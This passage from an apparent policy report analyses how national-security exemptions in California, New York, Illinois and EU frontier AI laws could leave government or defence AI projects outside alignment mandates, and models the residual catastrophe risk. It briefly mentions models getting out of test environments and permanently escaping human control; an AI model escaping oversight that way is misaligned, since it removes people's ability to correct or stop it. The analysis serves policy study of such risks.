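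SB 53's exemption for conflicting federal contracts could be the most damaging part of the law to copy into an alignment mandate. Under a mandate with the same clause, the Pentagon could order a version of a model trained without the required alignment technique. Because the contract would strictly conflict with the statute, the duty would not apply to that version. A drafter could prevent this by limiting the clause to conflicts over disclosure, so that a contract could keep a safety report secret but not cancel the safety work.

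### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois modeled their laws on California's, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's enacted *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeat California's exclusion for lawful federal activity word for word, but they differ from California's law on other points that affect government work.

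| Point | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Government body as developer | "Person" undefined | Outside the definition of "person" | Outside the definition of "person" |
| Conflict with a federal contract | The contract prevails | No provision | No provision |
| Exempt research bodies | None | Empire AI; academic research at New York colleges | None |
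| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Both newer laws define "person" with a list of private bodies that ends in "any other nongovernmental organization or group of persons acting in concert". This removes the doubt California's law left about agencies, but creates doubt about partnerships between agencies and companies. The list includes joint ventures, yet the closing words imply that every body on it is nongovernmental. If the Department of Energy and three companies formed a venture to train a model, the venture could claim to be governmental. Each company would still be a person, however, and a state could argue that the companies had initiated the training.

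New York's exemption for colleges depends on both actor and purpose, because it applies only while they engage in academic research. A university with a defence grant would be exempt if the project counted as academic research. The exemption for Empire AI, a state-backed research-computing consortium of New York universities, has no such limit. The New York law also covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, so it may not cover a government version on a classified network in Virginia.

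Only Illinois requires an audit. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year and give it the unredacted versions of published documents. To protect national security, the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no notes. State officials receive a redacted copy of the audit report, so a private auditor may see more than the Attorney General does. This is evidence that secrecy does not rule out all inspection by outsiders. But the auditor checks compliance with a framework that already excludes risks from lawful federal activity, and the statute has no provision for documents that require a federal clearance.

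All three states also let a federal reporting scheme replace their own if it is at least roughly as strict. California accepts one even if the state never receives a report. Developers must send copies of the federal reports to New York's office, and Illinois requires the federal scheme to include independent audits as well. This could provide substitute oversight for classified incidents, with reports going to federal officials who hold the right clearances. The federal scheme would have to exist before a state could accept it, and requiring it to be equivalent would give the states some reason to examine its quality.

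### What a state may require of federal agencies and their contractors

State legislators could not have covered federal agencies in their AI safety laws. The US Constitution's Supremacy Clause places federal law above state law, and in *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819) the Supreme Court inferred that a state may not tax or control the federal government's operations. Lawyers call this protection intergovernmental immunity. In *Johnson v. Maryland* (1920), for example, the court held that Maryland could not punish a Post Office driver for carrying the mail without a state driving licence. For the same reason, California could not order the NSA to publish a safety framework.

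Congress can consent to state regulation of federal facilities, but it must do so clearly. Congress had told federal installations to comply with state pollution rules, but in *Hancock v. Train* (1976) the Supreme Court held that installations in Kentucky did not need state air-pollution permits because the law did not plainly mention permits.

Federal contractors get less protection from state law than the federal government itself does. North Dakota required companies that shipped liquor to military bases to label the bottles and file monthly reports, and the federal government objected that this raised its costs. A divided Supreme Court upheld both rules in *North Dakota v. United States* (1990). Under the leading opinion, a state may regulate those who deal with the government if it neither regulates the government itself nor discriminates against it or its suppliers. The reporting rules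 in SB 53 look much like North Dakota's, and they apply to every frontier developer, whoever its customers are.

Discrimination is the easier mistake for a legislature to avoid. In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a workers' compensation law that applied only to people employed on the federal clean-up of the Hanford nuclear site. A state law that imposed special alignment duties on defence suppliers would risk the same result, so a state mandate should apply generally.

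Three other cases show where a general law may still fail.

- **Licences.** In *Leslie Miller, Inc. v. Arkansas* (1956) a state could not require a building contractor to obtain a state licence before working on an Air Force base, because the federal government had already judged the contractor fit for the job.
- **Federal facilities.** In *Goodyear Atomic Corp. v. Miller* (1988) the Supreme Court accepted that a federally owned facility is immune from direct state regulation even when a private company runs it, unless Congress clearly agrees otherwise. Contractors run most of the Department of Energy's national laboratories.
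- **Control of federal operations.** In *GEO Group v. Newsom* (2022) a federal appeals court ruled that California's ban on private detention centres probably could not apply to a company holding immigration detainees, since the ban would override a federal agency's decision about how to do its work.

Requirements in New York and Illinois may conflict with the rule on licences. Both states require a large developer to have a current disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs before it can develop or operate a frontier model there. For a company working solely for the Pentagon, this resembles a licence. But the state does not judge whether the company is fit to do the work, so a court might well treat the statement as another report rather than a licence.

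A government contractor is more likely to escape a duty to use a particular alignment technique than a duty to report, because the first duty controls the design of what the government buys. The nearest precedent is *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine helicopter pilot drowned after a crash, and his father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. The Supreme Court held that state law cannot make a military contractor liable for a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers known to the contractor but not to the government.

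*Boyle* concerned lawsuits for damages, so it applies to safety regulation only by analogy. By that analogy, a state could require the technique in a commercial model that the Pentagon later buys, because no federal specification conflicts with the requirement. The state would probably lose if the Pentagon had specified a model trained without the technique, but it would have a good case if the contract left the matter open.

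The Constitution therefore did not compel California to write its exemptions as it did. Federal agencies' immunity from state regulation does not stop a state from requiring a private company to assess what could go wrong when an agency uses its model. California's contract exemption is also broader than the one courts recognize, because it applies to any conflicting contract term, whether or not the term serves a significant federal interest. A federal mandate would avoid the problem, because Congress can bind both agencies and contractors.

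### Ordinary agencies and national security systems

Federal agencies follow two sets of rules for the AI they use. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, covers ordinary agency use. When an AI system's output is a main basis for decisions that seriously affect people, the agency must test the system before deployment and assess its impact. The memorandum does not cover AI used as a component of a national security system. Those systems come under separate policy, including Trump's memorandum NSPM-11.

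Whether a system counts as a national security system depends on its function rather than on the agency that owns it. The definition in federal information-security law covers systems that involve intelligence, military command, weapons, or codes and ciphers for national security, and any system critical to a military or intelligence mission. Routine administration such as payroll does not count as critical to a mission. A system also qualifies if special procedures for classified information protect it at all times. The Pentagon's payroll software can therefore come under M-25-21, while an intelligence tool at a civilian agency does not. A government version of a model may move from one set of rules to the other when an agency installs it on a classified network.

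A system that a contractor runs for an agency also counts. If an alignment mandate used the same line, it would still cover a company's commercial training run, since no agency uses the computers. It would probably exempt a training cluster that a contractor operates for the NSA, before anyone knew what the model could do.

M-25-21 regulates what agencies do with AI. It imposes no general duty on private developers to make their models safe, so neither half of the federal division substitutes for a mandate.

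### Executive Order 14409

The federal government's main measure on private frontier models is an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). He gave officials 60 days to build a two-part scheme.

Trump's AI executive order sets up a classified benchmarking process that measures the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". The order also sets up a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will get it early. An earlier draft set the period at 90 days, according to *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access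 to frontier models* (Tom's Hardware).

The 30-day period comes before the developer releases the model to those other partners, which may be well before the public gets it. State law is mostly compatible with this timing. Under SB 53, access for evaluation is not deployment, so the developer owes no transparency report while the NSA tests the model. The report is due when the developer releases the model to a bank or a power company that will use it, because that release counts as deployment.

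Trump also ruled out using this part of the order to require a licence or any other permit for new models. A developer can therefore decline to take part, or release a model that tested badly, without breaching the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, warns of gaps if major developers stay out, if officials define covered models narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks. It also notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, which may make companies reluctant to refuse when officials invite them to volunteer.

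The order contains no exemption for government projects, and it does not need one, because it imposes no duty on developers. It also does not assign anyone to examine models that the government builds for itself. The Department of War, which includes the NSA, both examines commercial models and buys them. Its examiners have skill and access to secrets that civilian testers lack, but as a buyer the department also has an interest in getting capable models soon.

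The benchmarks would leave out much of what an alignment mandate is meant to address. A model's skill at breaking into computers affects how much damage it could do if it escaped control, but it does not show whether the model pursues the goals its developers intended. The Congressional Research Service describes the order as part of a shift from AI safety, including alignment with human values, towards protecting AI and other systems from attack.

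The order's text does not distinguish between closed models and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A company can withdraw a closed model after a bad test result, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied. In any such scheme, an exemption for open-weight models would therefore remove review where skipping it is hardest to correct later.

### Pending federal bills and preemption

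A federal mandate may also displace state laws, which is called preemption. As of early December 2026, Congress has not enacted preemption for AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

The administration has tried other ways to limit state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court and cut some broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would displace conflicting state AI laws by implication. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information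 Center, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to displace state laws this way. He is right that an executive order alone cannot repeal a state law, but a court could still strike down a state law on other grounds, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law validly preempts it.

Political pressure has worked faster than litigation. In February 2026, the White House wrote to a leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia. The bill had cleared a Utah House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

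Two members of Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the draft would also write existing federal AI programmes into law. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against the preemption.

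The same two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Section 9(b) would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, which are the core of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. The bill would not affect state rules on AI deployers and users or on a state's own purchases.

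On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a revised bill with "floor preemption", which would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal law does. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, so the question passes to a Democratic Congress in January 2027.

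A reader checking whether the revised bill exempts government projects should start with its definitions of "developer" and of the risks that a developer must manage, since the state laws placed their exemptions there, and then look at the end of the bill for any clause on federal contracts or classified work. An exemption in a federal law would also do more harm than the same words in a state law if it came with full preemption. If Congress exempted models built for national security and barred the states from regulating developers, a company training such a model would lose the state duties that bind it today, including the assessment of internal use and the report on a loss of control that injures someone, and no federal duty would replace them. If the federal law instead set a floor that states could exceed, a state could argue that its law was more protective because it covered those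 companies, within the limits of intergovernmental immunity.

The case for a single national rule is stronger for frontier models than for most AI. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports a debate on 1 December in which Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade group, argued that companies need one standard across all fifty states. Fiefia opposed broad preemption and called three years "a lifetime in AI", but he thought the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

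## Finding out which frontier projects fall outside the law

A gap in a law is dangerous only if someone builds a dangerous system that the law doesn't cover. Critics of national-security exemptions suspect that the exempt projects are the most capable ones. As of late 2026, enough contracts, budgets and computer specifications are public to test this for the United States. There is much less evidence about China.

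### How the Pentagon gets its models

Private companies train the most capable American models, and the Pentagon buys access to them. On 14 July 2025, its digital and AI office announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, under a "commercial-first approach" (CDAO, 2025). *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract papers that the news site The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting", and those prototypes became the basis of the AI tools on the Pentagon's classified networks.

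On 1 May 2026 the War Department announced agreements with eight suppliers to run their AI on its classified networks. The department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Fewer than eight of them train frontier models. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* explains that Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle also provide computing environments for running models, and that NVIDIA's agreement centres on its open Nemotron models. Reflection, a start-up, had not released a model.

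The department has not published what it pays under the May agreements. Noury (2026) asked about the financial terms for *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* and got no immediate reply. In July Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked Hegseth for the full text of all eight agreements. She complained that Congress knew little about them except that they allow "lawful operational use" on classified systems.

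The 2025 contracts, at least, look too small to pay for a frontier project. *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026) reports that Argonne National Laboratory, a federal laboratory near Chicago, wants to build one large AI computing centre and expects the first phase alone to cost $6 billion or more. Two hundred million dollars over two years pays for engineers to adapt a model the company has already trained.

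Officials also describe government users as behind the public. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said it had been a mistake to rely solely on Anthropic's model, because the company might not have kept up with the frontier. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that, after a dispute over contract terms, the department had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work to other vendors by September 2026. An unnamed official told her that work that took 20 minutes with Claude at home took four hours on government systems.

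That last comparison is one official's estimate and concerns GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform, where the official could not build agents or connect a model to an inbox. It is evidence about the tools around the models, not about what runs on classified networks.

In a June 2026 memorandum published by the White House, Trump told national-security agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI. The memorandum allows them to develop their own as a fallback, where security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable.

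### Government versions, and what secrecy hides

A contract document from the lawsuit lists "OpenAI Mission Models", meaning models "designed for national security use cases" that have "minimal refusal rates". According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), OpenAI says it rejected the phrase about refusals and that the signed contract omits it. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew that confirmation. The agreement OpenAI signed for the classified networks on 27 February 2026 has a section under the same "Mission Models" heading, but the government blacked out the section's text.

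The public has good evidence that OpenAI agreed to work on a national-security version, but almost none about what OpenAI changed. Refusing less does not necessarily make a model less aligned, but outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI removed only the refusals.

Outsiders also don't know how agencies have retrained the models they received, or what is in the classified annex that Trump ordered for his memorandum. The same secrecy might hide an entire frontier project.

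The government probably could not hide a frontier project that it built from scratch. A frontier training run needs tens of thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, so chip makers, builders and power companies would know that something large was being built. The lack of any sign of such a site is therefore decent evidence that none exists, though it isn't conclusive, since the Manhattan Project stayed secret while employing over a hundred thousand people. It is very weak evidence about whether the government is secretly retraining an existing model, because retraining takes a small fraction of the computing power.

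The hardest case to detect would be a company that trains a model for an intelligence agency in a data centre it already owns. It would order no extra chips, and its staff would have signed secrecy agreements.

### The Genesis Mission

If the US government builds its own frontier model, it will most likely do so through the Genesis Mission. Trump launched the mission by executive order on 24 November 2025 and put the Department of Energy in charge. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the text of the order, compares the mission's urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's and calls for computers capable of "large-scale model training".

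The department has funded narrower work. The order asks for "domain-specific foundation models", meaning models for particular sciences. The first-year cohort has 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* describes the largest recent batch, which includes work on fusion, rare-earth extraction, enzymes and particle accelerators. The department now uses "Super Intelligence" as its name for AI in general, so the words in its announcements are not evidence of anything more ambitious.

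The computers are modest too. Lux, the first large machine the department added for Genesis, opened at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee in November 2026. TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* calculates from official specifications that Lux has about 4,030 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that train AI models) and gives its peak speed as 20 exaflops in 8-bit arithmetic (2 × 10^19 operations per second).

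Those figures allow a rough test against California's threshold for a frontier model, 10^26 operations in training. Suppose a training run achieves 40 per cent of peak speed:

10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 2 × 10^19) = 1.25 × 10^7 seconds, or about 145 days.

Running full-time, Lux could therefore cross the legal threshold in five months. But Genesis gets only half of Lux's time, so the run would take ten months and leave Genesis no time on the machine for fusion research or river forecasting. No published plan proposes such a run, and commercial developers would have moved on to newer models by the time it finished.

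Money is the other limit. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking* reports that both chambers of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft offers about $468 million for Genesis-related work. Industry partners have promised $2.5 billion, but as in-kind support such as computing and model access. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the donors include OpenAI, Google and even Anthropic.

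The laboratories already rely on those companies. Argonne's service for researchers runs open models from Google, Meta and OpenAI alongside AuroraGPT, which Argonne developed, according to MeriTalk's *DOE’s Argonne Lab Debuts AI Inference Service for Researchers*. Oak Ridge connected AlphaEvolve, a Google system that improves computer code, to its Frontier supercomputer. A government that secretly had more advanced AI than Google would have less reason to use Google's.

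Genesis is far from being the world's most capable AI project, but it could still be dangerous. A specialised biology model could do harm without being a frontier model. In his June memorandum, Trump told the energy secretary to use Genesis for national-security missions as well.

### What the record holds on China

In China, too, the best-known models come from companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. In 2021 the government-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released Wu Dao 2.0, one of the largest models of its day, but companies have since taken the lead.

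The Chinese state has large computers. The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* reports that LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, has led the Top500 ranking since June 2026. The ranking is weak evidence about frontier AI because it measures the high-precision arithmetic used in scientific simulation, whereas AI training uses low-precision arithmetic. ORNL's Lux, which was designed for AI, ranks only fourteenth. The list also depends on owners submitting their machines, and it showed no other big new system from China.

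Published evidence shows the People's Liberation Army (PLA) adapting models built by others. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers, some from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had built ChatBIT, a military question-answering tool, on Meta's open-weight model Llama. In October 2025 it reported that a dozen PLA tenders from that year mentioned DeepSeek and one mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied more than 2,800 notices of Chinese military AI contracts from 2023 and 2024. It found many young private firms among the winners, although the top winners were still state-owned defence groups and research institutes.

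A tender shows what an army unit wanted to buy, not what it put into service, and the PLA has no reason to advertise its most sensitive projects. The evidence therefore supports only the modest conclusion that the visible part of Chinese military AI depends on commercial and open models, much as the American part does. An army that downloads an open model also gets whatever alignment the developer trained into it, at least until someone retrains the model.

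### Four questions for placing a project

An investigator who hears of a new project can place it by asking four things, roughly in this order.

1. **Who trains the model?** A company that exceeds the computing threshold is a potential developer under both the EU AI Act and California's SB 53. A government laboratory probably is not one in California. Chip orders, data-centre permits and contract notices are the best places to look.
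2. **Who receives it?** Delivery to any outside customer, even a spy agency, brings in SB 53's rules on deployment. If nobody outside receives the model, the rules on internal use decide the matter.
3. **For what purpose?** The European exemption turns on this. The statement of work in a contract is better evidence than a press release.
4. **Does any civilian version exist?** If it does, the developer owes safety work on the shared model anyway, and the investigator needs to find out only how the government version differs. If it doesn't, the exemption may cover everything.

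For OpenAI's Mission Models, for example, OpenAI trains the models, the Pentagon receives them, and the purpose is national security. The fourth answer matters most. Because OpenAI sells closely related models to the public, both laws apply to the base model, and it is unclear only whether they cover the later changes. The result would have been different for Reflection in July 2026, when it had an agreement for classified networks but no public model to compare with the Pentagon's.

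### Six projects under two laws

The table assumes that each model used more than 10^26 operations, which also exceeds the European threshold, and that each company has revenues over $500 million. Unless otherwise noted, the customer is a European body in the European column and a US federal body in the Californian one. "Inside" means the law's main duties on developers apply.

| Project | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
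|---|---|---|
| Public model, also sold to a ministry | Inside; the ministry's military use is outside | Inside; the company need not assess risk from lawful federal activity |
| Government version that the company fine-tunes | Finished system outside; model duties **doubtful**, but they probably continue | Inside; **doubtful** whether the version needs its own report |
| Model that a company trains only for an intelligence agency | Finished system outside; model duties **doubtful** | Inside; **doubtful** how many duties a conflicting federal contract suspends |
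| Model that a state laboratory trains and keeps | Probably outside; **doubtful** if the laboratory also supplies others | Probably outside; **doubtful** if a private contractor runs the laboratory |
| Military system that later goes to a police force | Inside from then on for ordinary policing; the police must ensure compliance | Company's duties continue, but the transfer alone adds none; the police are outside |
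| Model used only inside the company that built it | **Doubtful** | Inside |

European law probably covers the fine-tuned version, though this isn't settled. In its guidelines, the European Commission treats a provider's later changes to its own model as part of the original model's life, so a company can't escape its duties just by training the model a little more.

The state laboratory is the only project in the table that probably falls outside both laws altogether. In Europe, a laboratory like those in Genesis might not need the national-security exemption, because Article 2(6) excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. In California, a private operator such as UT-Battelle, which runs Oak Ridge, might count as a "person", but the federal laboratory's immunity from state regulation would probably still defeat a claim under the state's law.

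The last row deserves more attention than it usually gets. Developers generally use a new model themselves before they sell it, so the most capable model in the world at any given time is probably unreleased. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it to the public.

Pistillo, who works at the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, calls the European position an open question. He concludes that the Act arguably covers internal use, because its definition of "putting into service" includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". The exception is a model that the company develops and uses solely for scientific research. A company that uses its best model to design the next one would surely claim that exemption. It might also argue that the work happens in San Francisco, outside the Union. If the company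 later releases the model in Europe, its duties on systemic risk also cover the period before release, so the law is weakest for models that are never released.

Public evidence suggests that commercial laboratories, rather than national-security agencies, train the most capable models. The agencies receive versions of these models after some delay, and the exemptions mainly affect what happens to those versions afterwards. For the laboratories' own systems, the gap in European law concerns internal use rather than defence.

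### What would change the picture

Argonne's proposed computing centre would be one sign of change. The laboratory wants the equivalent of 100,000 GPUs, about 25 times as many as Lux has. If those GPUs were as fast as Lux's, the 145 days calculated above would fall to about six. In October 2025, HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer* covered the announcement of a machine that size for Argonne, but in July 2026 the laboratory was still asking who might fund it and on what terms.

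Congress could change things faster. In its 2024 annual report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as systems at least as good as people across all cognitive domains. The commission wanted the government to give leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies multi-year contracts and top priority for the supplies they need. These companies would still do the work, with government funding.

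In "The Project", a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner forecasts that the US government will be running an AGI effort in secure facilities by 2027 or 2028, because officials will not leave such a powerful technology to start-ups. He doesn't think this requires formal nationalisation. The companies might work with the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or merge their efforts in a joint venture. He offers this mainly as a forecast, though he clearly thinks the alternative is worse.

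Such a project could be very large. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that if the United States pooled its chips and spent the same share of its income as it did on the Apollo programme, it could train a model with about 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027, two thousand times California's threshold. The exempt project would then be the most capable one by a wide margin, which would make the critics' premise true.

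Congress does not appear ready to fund an AI project on the scale of the Apollo programme, having just refused $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI office. A president would also struggle to take over the AI companies without Congress. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, and the Constitution requires the government to pay compensation for property it takes.

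The government may not need to own the companies to control them. Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke argued in *Soft Nationalization* (2024) that Washington would probably increase its control step by step, through contracts, security rules and similar tools. Events in June 2026 fit their account well. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5 and gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't tell citizens from foreigners, so it switched the model off worldwide. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

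If officials can do that with a letter, they would gain less from nationalisation than it seems. But the episode also shows how quickly they will act once a model alarms them, and a much more alarming model might make them want more than a letter. A state-led project looks unlikely in the next year or two, but the chance is not near zero.

Some people would welcome a single government-run project on safety grounds. It would have no domestic competitor, so its managers could stop for six months to apply an alignment technique without losing customers. The state can also vet staff and guard model weights against foreign spies better than a start-up can. A president could order the project to use the technique without waiting for legislation.

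Each of these advantages depends on who is in charge. Managers who think that China is close behind will not feel free to stop. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang add in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that China would be unlikely to ignore a huge desert facility, which would be easy to spot, and might race harder or try to sabotage it. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson find the effect on racing unclear and tentatively oppose a merger, largely because it would concentrate so much power in one place. A single secret project would also have to rely on its own inspectors to notice a skipped safety test, whereas today a competitor, a journalist or a state official may find out.

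The project's legal form would determine how much current law still applied. With the commission's plan, the companies would remain developers under the state laws. It is unclear whether the New York and Illinois laws would cover the joint venture that Aschenbrenner imagines. If the government hired the researchers and trained the model at a federal laboratory, no state law would apply to the project, and a federal safety law would have to name the government to bind it.

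## Estimating how much risk an exemption leaves

If we knew how much risk each frontier project carries, we could use simple arithmetic to work out how much of an alignment mandate's benefit remains when one project is exempt. Nobody can supply those numbers yet, but the arithmetic shows which of them matter most.

### The formula and a worked example

Suppose that any one developer could cause the catastrophe within some fixed period. Call the chance that developer 1 does so p1, the chance that developer 2 does so p2, and so on. The world escapes only if every developer avoids it. If the developers' failures are independent of one another, the chance of escape is the product of their separate chances of avoiding it, so:

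total risk = 1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)…(1 − pn)

The total risk is always at least as high as the risk from the most dangerous developer, however careful the others are. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns of a "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome.

This example assumes five developers, one of which is ahead of the others and racing. The numbers are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, and they don't estimate any real developer's risk.

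| Developer | Assumed risk without the technique | Assumed risk with it |
|---|---|---|
| Each of four ordinary developers | 4% | 1% |
| The leading, racing developer | 12% | 3% |

The leader's risk is higher partly because its models can do more and partly because it is in a hurry. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing leaves developers less time for safety research at each level of capability, so they reach each new level knowing less about how to make it safe.

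With no mandate, the total risk is 1 − (0.96)^4 × 0.88, or 25.3 per cent. The other cases work the same way.

| Rule | Total risk | Share of the full mandate's benefit |
|---|---|---|
| No mandate | 25.3% | 0% |
| Full mandate | 6.8% | 100% |
| Mandate that exempts the leader | 15.5% | 53% |
| The same, after two ordinary developers move their work into exempt status | 20.5% | 26% |

A full mandate lowers the risk of catastrophe by 18.4 percentage points. Exempting the leader leaves a reduction of 9.8 points, about 53 per cent of that benefit. The law would still be well worth having, but most of the remaining risk would come from the exempt developer. If two ordinary developers then put their work under the exemption and stop using the technique, only about a quarter of the benefit remains.

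These results change if only the leader can cause the catastrophe, perhaps because only its models can defeat everyone's defences. The total risk is then the leader's own, which is 12 per cent without a mandate, 3 per cent with a full one, and 12 per cent again if the mandate exempts the leader. That exemption removes the mandate's whole benefit, but exempting an ordinary developer would add no risk.

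The right assumption depends on the catastrophe. Several developers' models may soon be able to help someone kill 50 people, but permanently escaping human control might require abilities that only one project's models have until the others catch up some months later.

### The input that matters most

The exempt project's risk relative to everyone else's matters most. The next table varies only the leader's risk and keeps the assumption that the technique removes three quarters of it.

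| Leader's assumed risk without the technique | No mandate | Leader exempt | Full mandate | Benefit that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (same as the others) | 18.5% | 7.8% | 4.9% | 79% |
| 12% | 25.3% | 15.5% | 6.8% | 53% |
| 30% | 40.5% | 32.8% | 11.1% | 26% |

The technique's effectiveness matters much less to this comparison. If it only halved each developer's risk, the full mandate would leave 13.3 per cent instead of 6.8. The law's benefit would be smaller, but exempting the leader would still preserve about 54 per cent of it. Foreign developers beyond the law's reach don't change that share, because they add risk under every version of the mandate and shrink the benefit of each in the same proportion.

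Nobody can measure the exempt project's risk. No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe of the kind in question, so there is no record from which to calculate a frequency. Incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face show that models can get out of a test environment, but how often an escape would end in disaster depends on defences that nobody has tried on that scale. Laboratory tests mostly measure what a model can do, not how likely it is to do it in an unfamiliar situation. If the project is secret, outsiders don't have even those test results.

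Researchers who need a figure for the risk therefore take one from other work. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models two rival AI powers and assumes a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe if AI development proceeds at full speed. He takes that figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats 25 per cent as the lower end of the range. He says that these numbers are not estimates. With inputs this uncertain, researchers can't know to the nearest percentage point how much of a real mandate's benefit would survive an exemption.

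An exempt project's risk is easier to rank than to measure. An investigator can ask whether the project uses more computing power than the covered ones, gives its models more freedom to act alone, connects them to weapons or critical networks, or skips tests that the others run. The answers may show whether the project belongs nearer the top or the bottom row of the table, but they won't show whether its risk is 12 or 20 per cent.

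The formula also assumes that developers fail independently, which is doubtful. They hire from the same small pool of researchers and copy each other's training methods, so laboratories are likely to share flaws. In the extreme case, all five would fail in the same circumstances, and the total risk would equal the largest single risk. That is 12 per cent both without a mandate and with the leader exempt, so the exemption would again remove the whole benefit. The truth is presumably between full independence and this extreme, which makes 53 per cent look generous for these inputs.

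### Whether a racing project would skip the technique

All of this assumes that the exempt leader does not use the technique. The standard model of why it might not comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI.

1. Each team has a capability, c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, µ (the Greek letter mu). When µ is large, skill mostly decides the race. When µ is small, a team can gain a lot by cutting safety.
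2. Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
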